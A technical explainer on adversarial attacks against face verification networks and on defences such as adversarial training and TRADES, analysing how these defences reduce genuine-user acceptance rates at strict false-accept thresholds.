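# Adversarial training and input purification for face recognition, and what they cost genuine users

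## How face verification works and how its errors are counted

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, payment services to approve transactions, and border gates to compare a traveller with a stored picture. Current systems use a deep neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. When two embeddings are similar enough, the system accepts the photographs as a match.

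An attacker can move a photograph's embedding a long way by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The system may then fail to recognise the owner of the face, or mistake the attacker for somebody else. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences for face networks, most of them between 2019 and 2024. Some retrain the network on attacked images, and others clean each image before it reaches the network.

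Either kind of defence can also disturb ordinary users' photographs and lock some of those users out. How many depends on how strict the system is, and accuracy on a benchmark, the most common measure of performance, is a poor guide to the number. Following a photograph through the system shows why.

### From photograph to decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. Alignment raised the benchmark accuracy of FaceNet, an influential Google network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. The recognition network then computes an embedding from the aligned face.

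*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the method behind many of the networks in the defence literature, works this way. It locates five facial points, crops the face to 112 by 112 pixels and passes the crop through a convolutional network of 50 or 100 layers, which outputs an embedding of 512 numbers. Scaling the embedding to length one makes each face a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions, so only the angle between two embeddings matters when comparing faces. The standard similarity score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

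Some authors work with squared distance instead of cosine. The choice makes no difference, because for vectors of length one

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. A small distance and a high cosine are the same thing.

The last step compares the score with a match threshold. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences for face recognition, used a squared distance of 1.445 for one ArcFace network. That converts to a cosine of about 0.28, or an angle of roughly 74 degrees. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so 74 degrees is already a marked resemblance.

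### What the ArcFace loss does

A face network has to work on people who were not in its training data, so it cannot simply learn a list of names. It has to learn embeddings that cluster tightly by person, with wide gaps between the clusters. Training nevertheless starts from a naming task. The network gets an extra final layer, which holds one direction (a "centre") for each of the $N$ people in the training set. For a training image of person $y$, let $\theta_j$ be the angle between the image's embedding and the centre of person $j$. The ArcFace loss is

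$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

With $m=0$, this is the ordinary softmax loss applied to angles, which is small when the embedding lies much closer to its own centre than to any other. The constant $s$, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, scales up the cosines so that their exponentials differ clearly.

The new term is $m$, the angular margin. Deng and colleagues set it to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and add it only to the angle between the image and its correct centre. Suppose an embedding lies 30 degrees from its own centre. Without the margin, the correct person's score would be 64 × cos 30°, or about 55. With the margin, the angle is treated as nearly 59 degrees, and the score drops to about 33. This lowered score must still exceed the scores for all the other people. An image that is already on the right side of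 the boundary therefore still produces a loss, and training keeps moving it towards its centre until it is well inside the boundary.

After training, the extra layer goes in the bin and only the embedding network remains.

The margin hardly improves accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of celebrity photographs from the web. Using the same architecture and training images, Deng and colleagues measured 99.53% with ArcFace and 99.08% with plain softmax. The gap was wider, 95.15% against 92.33%, on AgeDB, where the two photographs in a pair were taken decades apart. LFW is so easy that it leaves little room for a difference to show, so a defence that slightly lowers accuracy there may lower it more on harder benchmarks.

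### Dodging, impersonation and how attackers find them

In a dodging attack, the attacker alters a photograph so that it no longer matches the person it shows, for instance to avoid being identified from a watch list. In an impersonation attack, the attacker alters a photograph to match a chosen victim.

Yang and colleagues write both as optimisation problems. Let $D(x', x^r)$ be the squared distance between the embeddings of an altered image $x'$ and a reference image $x^r$. For dodging, the reference shows the same person as the original image $x$, and the attacker solves

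$$\max_{x'} D(x',x^r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon.$$

For impersonation, the reference image shows the victim, and the attacker minimises the same distance under the same constraint. The attack succeeds once the distance falls below the match threshold, whereas dodging requires a distance above it.

The constant $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the most common convention, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it caps the change to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

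*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a dot product to explain why such small changes have an effect. If a single linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ (a different $m$ from the margin above), an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 input values, so moving each by one step out of 255 shifts the output as much as taking about 148 typical values all the way from black to white. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

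A real network is not linear, but over short distances it behaves nearly enough as if it were. This suggests a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the distance with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of full size:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x,x^r)\big).$$

For impersonation the plus becomes a minus. One gradient computation suffices, so FGSM costs about as much as a single step of training.

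Its weakness is that the gradient at the starting image may point the wrong way a few pixel steps later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x^t,x^r))\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker reduces the difference to $\epsilon$.

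PGD became the standard test of a defence largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers started the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at many different altered images with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their images were handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, and they conceded that there might be altered images with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to, so surviving PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

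On faces, iterative attacks succeed with smaller changes than single-step attacks. For each pair of LFW photographs, Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. To make an undefended ArcFace network miss a genuine match, the single-step attack FGSM needed a median change of 2.39 pixel steps out of 255. A 20-step iterative attack, which they found about as strong as PGD, needed 1.72. Both attacks broke half of the genuine pairs with changes of less than one per cent of the brightness range.

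These attacks require the gradient, so the attacker must know the network. A white-box attacker knows both the network and any defence around it, a gray-box attacker knows the network but not the defence, and a black-box attacker knows neither. A black-box attacker can instead run the attack on a substitute network, and the altered image often fools the real one too. The most informative test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs specifically against that defence.

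Kilany and Mahfouz sort the defences into two families, adversarial training and preprocessing. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images at each step and trains the network to identify them correctly anyway, which amounts to minimising the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate under FGSM, the attack they had trained on, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Preprocessing alters or screens the image and leaves the network unchanged. It may use a simple filter such as JPEG compression, a generative model that redraws the face without the perturbation, or a detector that rejects suspicious images. Some systems purify only the images that a detector has flagged because, according to Kilany and Mahfouz, purifying genuine photographs as well can lead to high false reject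 rates.

### False accepts, true accepts and the threshold

A verification system can go wrong by accepting an impostor or by refusing a genuine user. Counting these errors requires two sets of test pairs: genuine pairs, which show the same person twice, and impostor pairs, which show two different people. For a threshold $\tau$ on the similarity score,

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs scoring above }\tau}{\text{all impostor pairs}},\qquad \mathrm{TAR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs scoring above }\tau}{\text{all genuine pairs}}.$$

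FAR is the false-accept rate and TAR is the true-accept rate. Many sources call FAR the false match rate (FMR) and use false non-match rate (FNMR) for the share of genuine pairs refused, which is 100% minus TAR.

Raising the threshold lowers both rates because the system rejects more impostors and more genuine users, so neither rate means much without the other. Patrick Grother, who ran the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can state the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm.

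In practice the operator picks a tolerable FAR and uses the impostor scores to set the threshold. For a FAR of 0.1% with a million impostor pairs, the operator sorts the scores from highest to lowest and places the threshold just below the thousandth, so that exactly 1,000 impostor pairs pass. The TAR is the share of genuine pairs that pass at the same threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots false match rate against threshold so that whoever deploys an algorithm can read off the threshold that suits their application.

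This procedure has two limitations. First, it needs many impostor pairs. LFW's standard test has 3,000, so a FAR of 0.1% rests on three pairs and a FAR of 0.01% on less than one. For this reason, *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation networks, gives its main LFW results at a FAR of 1%, which is far laxer than a security application would use. Second, the threshold depends on the impostor pairs used to set it, so its false match rate may not carry over to other people or photographs. In its work on demographic differences, NIST took a threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.003% on police mugshots and applied it unchanged to a different collection of photographs. NIST's 2017 results had already shown that false match rates vary with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people compared.

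Retraining a network or filtering its input shifts the impostor scores as well as the genuine ones, so a fair comparison requires setting the threshold to give the same FAR before and after the defence. If the old threshold stays in place, a change in how many genuine users are rejected may partly reflect the system becoming stricter or more lenient towards impostors.

The threshold also affects how hard the attacks are. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder, because the attacker has to bring the embedding closer to the victim's, and makes dodging easier, because a smaller change is enough to break a match. Yang and colleagues chose each network's threshold for the best accuracy on LFW. At that threshold, the iterative attack on their undefended ArcFace network needed a median change of 1.25 pixel steps for impersonation and 1.72 for dodging, even though they describe impersonation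 as generally the harder goal. At the stricter threshold of a payment system, dodging could well need the smaller change.

### Why accuracy is not TAR at a low FAR

Most papers on defences report accuracy on LFW or a similar benchmark. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, set out the protocol: 3,000 genuine pairs and 3,000 impostor pairs, split into ten parts, with a threshold computed to give the best accuracy for each part. Accuracy is then the share of pairs classified correctly. Since the two kinds of pair are equally numerous,

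$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{TAR}+1-\mathrm{FAR}\big).$$

This formula treats a false accept and a false refusal as equally bad, which a bank would not. Borsukiewicz and colleagues regard accuracy alone as insufficient for real systems because the two errors have such different consequences. Official tests do not rank algorithms by accuracy either. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) ranked them by the share of genuine pairs refused at a false match rate of one in a million for visa photographs, and one in 100,000 for mugshots taken many years apart.

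The threshold that gives the best accuracy is much less strict than that. Deng and colleagues' larger ArcFace networks reached 99.83% accuracy on LFW, which means about ten mistakes in 6,000 pairs. If half of those were false accepts, the FAR would be one in 600.

Deng and colleagues tested one of these networks, which is nearly flawless on LFW, at stricter settings on IJB-B, a collection of photographs and video frames with eight million impostor pairs. It accepted 95.42% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.01% and 91.27% at a FAR of 0.001%. At the lower FAR, it therefore refused almost one genuine pair in eleven. Part of the drop from its LFW results comes from the pictures, which are harder in IJB-B.

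An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the threshold because it uses only LFW photographs. *Face Search at Scale* (Wang, Otto and Jain, 2015) tested several systems on the standard 6,000 pairs, then under a stricter protocol that compares over 47 million pairs of LFW images per trial and reports TAR at a FAR of 0.1%. A commercial matcher classified 90.35% of the standard pairs correctly but accepted 58.56% of genuine pairs under the stricter protocol. Wang and colleagues' own network scored 96.95% and 83.39%. The two systems differed by less than seven points in accuracy but by about 25 points in TAR.

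A simple model shows where this comes from. **It is an illustration, not data.** Suppose that impostor and genuine scores follow normal distributions of the same width, with means at 0 and $d$, measured in standard deviations. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal population below $z$.

Accuracy is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint, $d/2$, where the two curves cross. A share $\Phi(d/2)$ of impostor pairs falls below it and the same share of genuine pairs falls above it, so the accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$.

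For a FAR of 0.1%, the threshold has to sit 3.09 standard deviations above the impostor mean, because only one in a thousand normally distributed values lies higher. The threshold doesn't depend on the genuine scores. The TAR is the share of genuine pairs that score above it, which is $\Phi(d-3.09)$.

| Separation $d$ | Best accuracy | FAR at the best-accuracy threshold | TAR at 0.1% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
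| 6 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 46.4% |
| 2.69 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 34.5% |

In the top row the two measures agree. In the bottom row accuracy has fallen by only about nine points, but the strict system, which used to accept practically every genuine user, now refuses about two in three. Accuracy holds up only because its threshold drops along with the genuine scores, to a point where one impostor in eleven gets through, and the operator of a strict system can't lower the threshold that way.

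These numbers are reliable in direction but not very reliable in size, as a rough check against Wang and colleagues' results shows. The commercial matcher's best accuracy of 90.35% corresponds to a $d$ of 2.60, for which the model predicts a TAR of about 31%, but the measured TAR was 58.56%. For their own network, the model predicts about 74%, but they measured 83.39%. Both predictions were too low. Genuine scores that spread more widely than impostor scores would produce this pattern, and differences between the two sets of pairs might too. The formula therefore can't be used to convert a published accuracy into a TAR. When a paper gives only the accuracy of a defended network, the share of genuine users it would refuse at a strict threshold could be anything from a modest minority to most of them, and finding out requires a measurement at that threshold.

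## Adversarial training of ArcFace from the RobFR benchmark

A few defended face networks have been tested at a strict threshold. For their benchmark RobFR, Yang and colleagues retrained ArcFace and several related networks on attacked photographs, released them, and reported their accuracy on LFW. In July 2025 another team tested four of the released networks at a FAR of 0.1%. Retraining had lowered ArcFace's accuracy on LFW by about twelve points, but at the strict threshold the four networks accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs.

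### Training against the worst perturbation

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked photographs labelled with the correct person. Yang and colleagues write the whole procedure as one min-max problem:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training photographs, $y_i$ is the person it shows and $\eta_i$ is the perturbation. The network $f$ has weights $\omega$, and $W$ holds one centre for each person in the training set. The loss $L$ can be the plain softmax loss or a margin loss such as ArcFace's. The developer minimises the loss (the outer minimum) under the perturbations an attacker would choose to maximise it (the inner maximum).

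Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it:

$$\eta_i^{t+1}=\Pi\big(\eta_i^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_i+\eta_i^{t}),y_i,W))\big).$$

Attackers use the same loop on a finished system, but with a different objective. During training, the attack raises the naming loss, which pushes a face away from its own centre and towards other people's. A finished system has no centres, and the attacker instead moves one photograph's embedding relative to another's. The people are also usually new to the network. So the defence works only if resistance to the first attack, on people in the training set, carries over to the second attack, on strangers.

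Yang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, a step size of 1/255 and nine steps, one more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so each weight update takes roughly ten times as much computation as in ordinary training. The photographs came from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about half a million images of some ten thousand people.

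In RobFR, PGD-AT is the version trained with the plain softmax loss. The versions with margin losses are named after the loss, so ArcFace-AT is adversarially trained ArcFace. CosFace-AT uses CosFace, a close relative of ArcFace that subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.

### TRADES and the price of stability

In PGD-AT the network learns from attacked photographs only. TRADES, a variant that Yang and colleagues also tested, gives the clean photograph a term of its own. It comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who began by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

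$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across.

Neither quantity has a useful gradient, because each just counts mistakes. TRADES replaces both with smooth substitutes. In the usual form for many classes, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets out, the objective is

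$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the set of class probabilities that the classifier outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output that an attacker can cause, whether or not the clean answer was right. The inner attack therefore maximises the change in output without using the correct label. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms, and is usually 6 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small object pictures.

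Zhang and colleagues used a small example to show why natural accuracy and robustness have to be balanced. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a natural error of zero. But every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe of the other class, so an attacker can change every prediction, and the error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its error under attack is also 50%. As the weight on the stability term grows, the solution to the TRADES objective moves from the first classifier to the second.

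The equivalent for faces is a network that maps every photograph to the same point on the sphere. It would be stable under attack, but it would accept everybody. The naming loss prevents this complete collapse because it rewards keeping different people apart, but the stability requirement still pushes training towards a single point.

Suppose that one of two otherwise similar people has a faint skin texture that changes pixel values by five steps out of 255. With a budget of eight steps, an attacker can erase the texture from one face or draw it on the other. A network that has to produce nearly the same embedding before and after the attack cannot make much use of the texture, so it has to rely on differences too large to redraw within the budget. Two strangers who look broadly alike then end up with similar embeddings, which raises impostor scores. Genuine scores also fall, because faint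 details may have helped the network match a poor photograph of someone to a good one.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) adversarially trained networks that embed other kinds of images, including cars, and found that attacks then moved the embeddings much less. Kilany and Mahfouz attribute the lower clean accuracy of adversarially fine-tuned ArcFace and CosFace to distortions of the embedding space. The 2025 measurements provide the most direct evidence of how close the embeddings of different people are to one another.

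### How much protection Yang and colleagues measured

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest successful change for the retrained networks in the same way as for the ordinary ones. The table gives the medians for the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), the 20-step attack used for the earlier figures. ArcFace's median for dodging rose nearly sixfold, from 1.72 pixel steps to 9.89, and its median for impersonation rose about ninefold.

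| Network | Clean accuracy on LFW | Median change for dodging (pixel steps) | Median change for impersonation (pixel steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary ArcFace | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| PGD-AT (softmax) | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| SphereFace-AT | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |
| CosFace-AT | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 |
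| AM-Softmax-AT | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 |

Adversarial training gave real protection, much more than any of the image filters in the same benchmark. The test was also fair in one important respect, because an adversarially trained network has no separate cleaning step for an attacker to get around, and Yang and colleagues computed their white-box attack on the defended network itself.

The figures are still upper limits, because the change BIM finds may not be the smallest one that works. A longer search from many starting points might succeed with a smaller change. Since the figures are medians, the attack succeeded on half of the pairs with smaller changes than the table lists.

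The protection also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Training capped the change to each pixel separately. Yang and colleagues also tried attacks that limit the overall size of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm), so the attacker can alter some pixels a lot and others hardly at all. The strongest of these, the Carlini and Wagner attack, solves an optimisation problem that balances the size of the change against the match score. For dodging, it needed a root-mean-square change of 0.81 pixel steps on ordinary ArcFace and 1.86 on ArcFace-AT. That is only 2.3 times as much, compared with nearly six times for the kind of attack used in training.

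TRADES gained little on faces. In RobFR, it beat PGD-AT by a quarter of a pixel step against dodging attacks and lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy. On images of objects, Zhang and colleagues had measured about 57% accuracy for TRADES under white-box attack, compared with at most about 47% for a set of earlier defences.

With adversarial training, all four margin losses did worse than plain softmax on clean photographs. This reverses the usual order, since ArcFace's margin slightly improves accuracy in ordinary training. A plausible reason is that the margin requires each image to sit well inside its own person's region while the attack pushes it out, and a network trained on half a million photographs may be unable to satisfy the margin under attack. ArcFace-AT resisted impersonation better than PGD-AT (11.42 steps against 10.23), possibly because of the margin, but resisted dodging slightly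 less well.

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten defended models, including PGD-AT and TRADES, coped better with conditions such as fog, blur or a noisy camera, and found only limited improvements. Learning to ignore small perturbations could have helped with these conditions too, and so won back some genuine users. In the same study, an undefended ArcFace network averaged 93.30% accuracy on LFW photographs corrupted in twenty different ways, each at five levels of severity. That is higher than the 87.7% ArcFace-AT scored on uncorrupted LFW photographs.

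### Did the ordinary networks have more training data?

Yang and colleagues trained their ordinary networks on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and their adversarial ones on CASIA-WebFace. Deng and colleagues report that CASIA has about 0.5 million images of 10,000 people, while MS1MV2, the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that they used, has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. The comparison between 99.7% and 87.7% therefore mixes the effect of the attack during training with that of a training set less than a tenth as large.

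The smaller training set accounts for only about 0.2 points of the 12-point gap on LFW, since an ordinary 50-layer ArcFace network trained on CASIA alone scored 99.53% in Deng and colleagues' comparison with plain softmax. Nearly all of the rest must come from adversarial training or from differences in how the two teams trained their networks.

At very strict thresholds the training set matters much more. Deng and colleagues trained the same 100-layer network on CASIA and on MS1MV2, then tested both versions on Trillion-Pairs, which has 0.4 trillion comparisons. At a FAR of one in a billion, the CASIA version accepted 21.45% of genuine pairs and the MS1MV2 version accepted 78.60%. On MegaFace, another large benchmark, the rates at a FAR of one in a million were 92.34% and 96.98%, but the MS1MV2 network was also deeper. Anyone who compared an adversarially trained CASIA network with an ordinary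 MS-Celeb-1M network at settings like these would wrongly attribute much of the training data's effect to the defence.

A FAR of 0.1% on LFW lies between these cases, but much closer to the easy end. Under the simple model with two normal curves of equal width, an accuracy of 99.53% corresponds to a TAR of about 98% at this FAR. The model is crude, but its TAR estimates have been too low where measurements exist, so an ordinary network trained on CASIA should accept nearly every genuine pair in LFW at this FAR.

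### Genuine users at a strict threshold

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) uses four defended networks from the RobFR library as targets for a new attack. Two were trained with PGD and two with TRADES, in each case one with the ArcFace loss and one with the CosFace loss. All four had a 50-layer backbone trained on CASIA. The researchers had to choose match thresholds for the attack, so the paper reports how many genuine pairs each network accepts at a FAR of 0.1%, which nobody had reported when the networks came out. It also reports how many each accepts at the threshold with the best accuracy.

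The accuracy itself follows from the second set. For the ArcFace network with PGD training (PGD-Arc) the best-accuracy threshold gave a TAR of 84.23% and a FAR of 7.23%, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(0.8423+1-0.0723)=0.885.$$

The last two columns of the table are calculations of this kind. The final column gives the TAR at 0.1% FAR that the equal-width normal model predicts from the accuracy.

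| Network | TAR at 0.1% FAR | TAR at best-accuracy threshold | FAR at best-accuracy threshold | Accuracy | Predicted TAR at 0.1% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Arc | 38.88% | 84.23% | 7.23% | 88.5% | 25% |
| PGD-Cos | 28.47% | 84.03% | 9.67% | 87.2% | 21% |
| TRADES-Arc | 12.84% | 59.53% | 16.63% | 71.5% | 3% |
| TRADES-Cos | 51.90% | 88.46% | 8.67% | 89.9% | 29% |

The accuracies for the two PGD networks are within about a point of the 87.7% and 86.2% that Yang and colleagues published for ArcFace-AT and CosFace-AT. A face network can do badly just because the test photographs were cropped differently from its training photographs, but given this agreement, that doesn't seem to have happened here.

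TRADES-Arc's accuracy of 71.5% is far below the 91.0% that Yang and colleagues reported for TRADES. They listed a single TRADES network and did not say that it used a margin loss. Perhaps TRADES and the ArcFace margin combine badly, or this training run failed. TRADES-Cos has the best TAR of the four, so TRADES-Arc's 12.84% is not a reliable guide to how much TRADES typically lowers TAR.

Even the best of them rejects nearly half of all genuine pairs, and PGD-Arc rejects 61%. An operator could go back to the best-accuracy threshold, where PGD-Arc rejects only 16%, but it would then accept one impostor in fourteen even without an attack, so neither setting would suit a payment service.

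Accuracy gives little warning of any of this. PGD-Arc and TRADES-Cos differ by 1.4 points in accuracy and by 13 points in TAR.

The normal model roughly predicts the scale of the damage for PGD-Arc. An accuracy of 88.5% corresponds to a separation of $d=2.40$ standard deviations, so the model predicts that $\Phi(2.40-3.09)$, or about 25%, of genuine pairs are accepted at the strict threshold. Kim and colleagues measured 38.88%. The model is too pessimistic for all four networks, probably because it assumes that genuine and impostor scores have the same spread. If they did, the two kinds of error would be equally common at the threshold that gives the best accuracy. At that threshold, PGD-Arc refused 15.8% of genuine pairs and accepted 7.2% of impostor pairs, as expected if genuine scores spread more widely. A wider spread leaves more genuine pairs above a strict threshold.

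### How close strangers come

According to Kim and colleagues, ordinary open-source networks typically have match thresholds at a cosine of around 0.2. To keep the FAR at 0.1%, PGD-Arc needed a threshold of 0.590, and TRADES-Arc needed 0.918. As angles, these thresholds are about 78 degrees for ordinary networks, 54 for PGD-Arc and 23 for TRADES-Arc.

For comparison, Deng and colleagues measured angles on LFW for their ordinary ArcFace network trained on CASIA. Photographs lay 28 degrees on average from the centre of the person they showed, and the nearest other person's centre was on average 67 degrees away. With TRADES-Arc, one pair of strangers in a thousand lies within 23 degrees, which is closer than a photograph in the ordinary network typically is to its own person's centre.

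Kim and colleagues published two thresholds for each network, with the FAR and TAR at both. If the scores are roughly normal, these are just enough to estimate the average scores. For PGD-Arc, the average is about 0.15 for impostor pairs and 0.54 for genuine pairs. For TRADES-Arc, the averages are about 0.72 and 0.81, whereas impostor pairs in an ordinary network average close to zero. The estimates are fitted to two points per curve, so the second decimal is unreliable, but a typical impostor pair in TRADES-Arc evidently scores almost as high as a typical genuine pair.

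The same calculation gives average impostor and genuine scores of 0.10 and 0.40 for PGD-Cos, and 0.61 and 0.77 for TRADES-Cos. Both TRADES networks map all faces into a small part of the sphere, while both PGD networks crowd them only slightly. This fits the training objectives, since TRADES explicitly rewards outputs that stay the same and PGD training does not. Crowding does no harm by itself, though. TRADES-Cos still keeps the most genuine users because its scores also vary less, so its impostor and genuine scores overlap less than the gap of 0.16 between their averages suggests.

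*THAT* (2021), a paper on large-scale adversarial training, points out that the divergence in the TRADES stability term sums over all classes, and that the many classes with tiny probabilities dominate the total. This may make TRADES a poor fit for faces. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, but CASIA has more than ten thousand people, nearly all of whom are irrelevant to any given photograph, so the term may mostly keep irrelevant probabilities steady. This would need testing on face networks before anyone could rely on it.

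All the strict-threshold figures are uncertain because a FAR of 0.1% on LFW corresponds to only three impostor pairs. With ordinary sampling error, the true FAR could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%, and the TARs would shift accordingly. The main finding is more reliable than the individual numbers, because a network that accepts only 84% of genuine pairs when it lets in 7% of impostors cannot accept anything like 99% at a stricter setting. A network with mathematically guaranteed robustness accepted 83.97% of genuine pairs in the same tests, which shows that the strict test can be passed.

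The strict threshold also changes what the protection figures mean. Yang and colleagues measured the 9.89 pixel steps for ArcFace-AT at its best-accuracy threshold, where several per cent of impostors are accepted without any attack. At a FAR of 0.1%, PGD-Arc fails to match 61% of genuine pairs even without an attack, so the median change needed for dodging, counted over all genuine pairs, is zero. The networks keep their resistance to impersonation at the strict threshold, and it should even increase, because the attacker must reach a higher similarity score.

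### An attack that builds a new face

The attack by Kim and colleagues generates a new face instead of perturbing a photograph. The target system accepts this face as the victim, even though it looks like somebody else, for instance a man when the victim is a woman. The attacker first collects photographs of people who share a chosen attribute and computes their embeddings with their own face network. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which those embeddings vary, and an image generator turns each direction into a synthetic face. The attacker then submits about a hundred of these faces to the target system, each paired with the victim's photograph, and records the similarity scores. Combining the directions with these scores as weights gives an embedding near the victim's, which the generator turns into a face with the chosen attribute.

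The attack worked over 93% of the time against Amazon's commercial face comparison service at its default threshold, and almost always against ordinary open-source networks. It never worked against the four adversarially trained networks at a FAR of 0.1%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch in scores. The recipe relies on the target's scores resembling those of the attacker's own network, but scores from adversarially trained networks follow a very different distribution, so the mixing proportions come out wrong. Their transfer test supports this explanation. When the attacker ignored the target's scores and built the face entirely with his own network, the success rate rose from zero to between 0.2% and 12%, depending on the network and the attribute. An attacker who knew about the shift could try rescaling the scores before mixing them, so the success rate may not stay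 at zero under an adaptive attack.

Strict thresholds also account for some of the protection. At the looser best-accuracy thresholds, the transfer version of the attack succeeded in 9% to 40% of cases against PGD-Arc and 47% to 83% against TRADES-Arc. Some of these successes would have occurred without the attack, since TRADES-Arc accepts one in six unrelated strangers at that setting. For TRADES-Cos, the attack's success rate in three of the five attribute groups was lower than the rate at which the model accepted ordinary strangers.

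Kim and colleagues also ran a conventional black-box attack, which estimates gradients from the scores over 20,000 iterations. It succeeded in impersonating the victim in fewer than 4% of cases on all four networks, even though it changed the images by much more than the usual budgets allow. The resistance to small perturbations that Yang and colleagues reported therefore seems to be real.

### Milder training and larger training sets

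Other reports show adversarial training reducing performance on clean images much less. *Biometrics* (2021), a review of the field, gives a drop from 99.13% to 98.27% on LFW, and *FaceGuard* (2020) lists an adversarially trained network with a TAR of 96.42%. The most likely explanation is that the training differed. A smaller perturbation budget or a weaker attack during training lets the network use more of the faint detail in a face, but it also leaves more for an attacker to exploit. A clean-performance figure for adversarial training therefore means little without a measure of the same network's protection against attack.

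The effect of a larger training set is also an open question. Half a million photographs was a small training set for a face network even in 2020, and Deng and colleagues' results show that more data can help considerably at strict thresholds. A network trained adversarially on six million photographs might accept many more genuine users. But with nine attack steps per image, one pass through MS1MV2 would take about as much computation as an ordinary pass through 58 million photographs.

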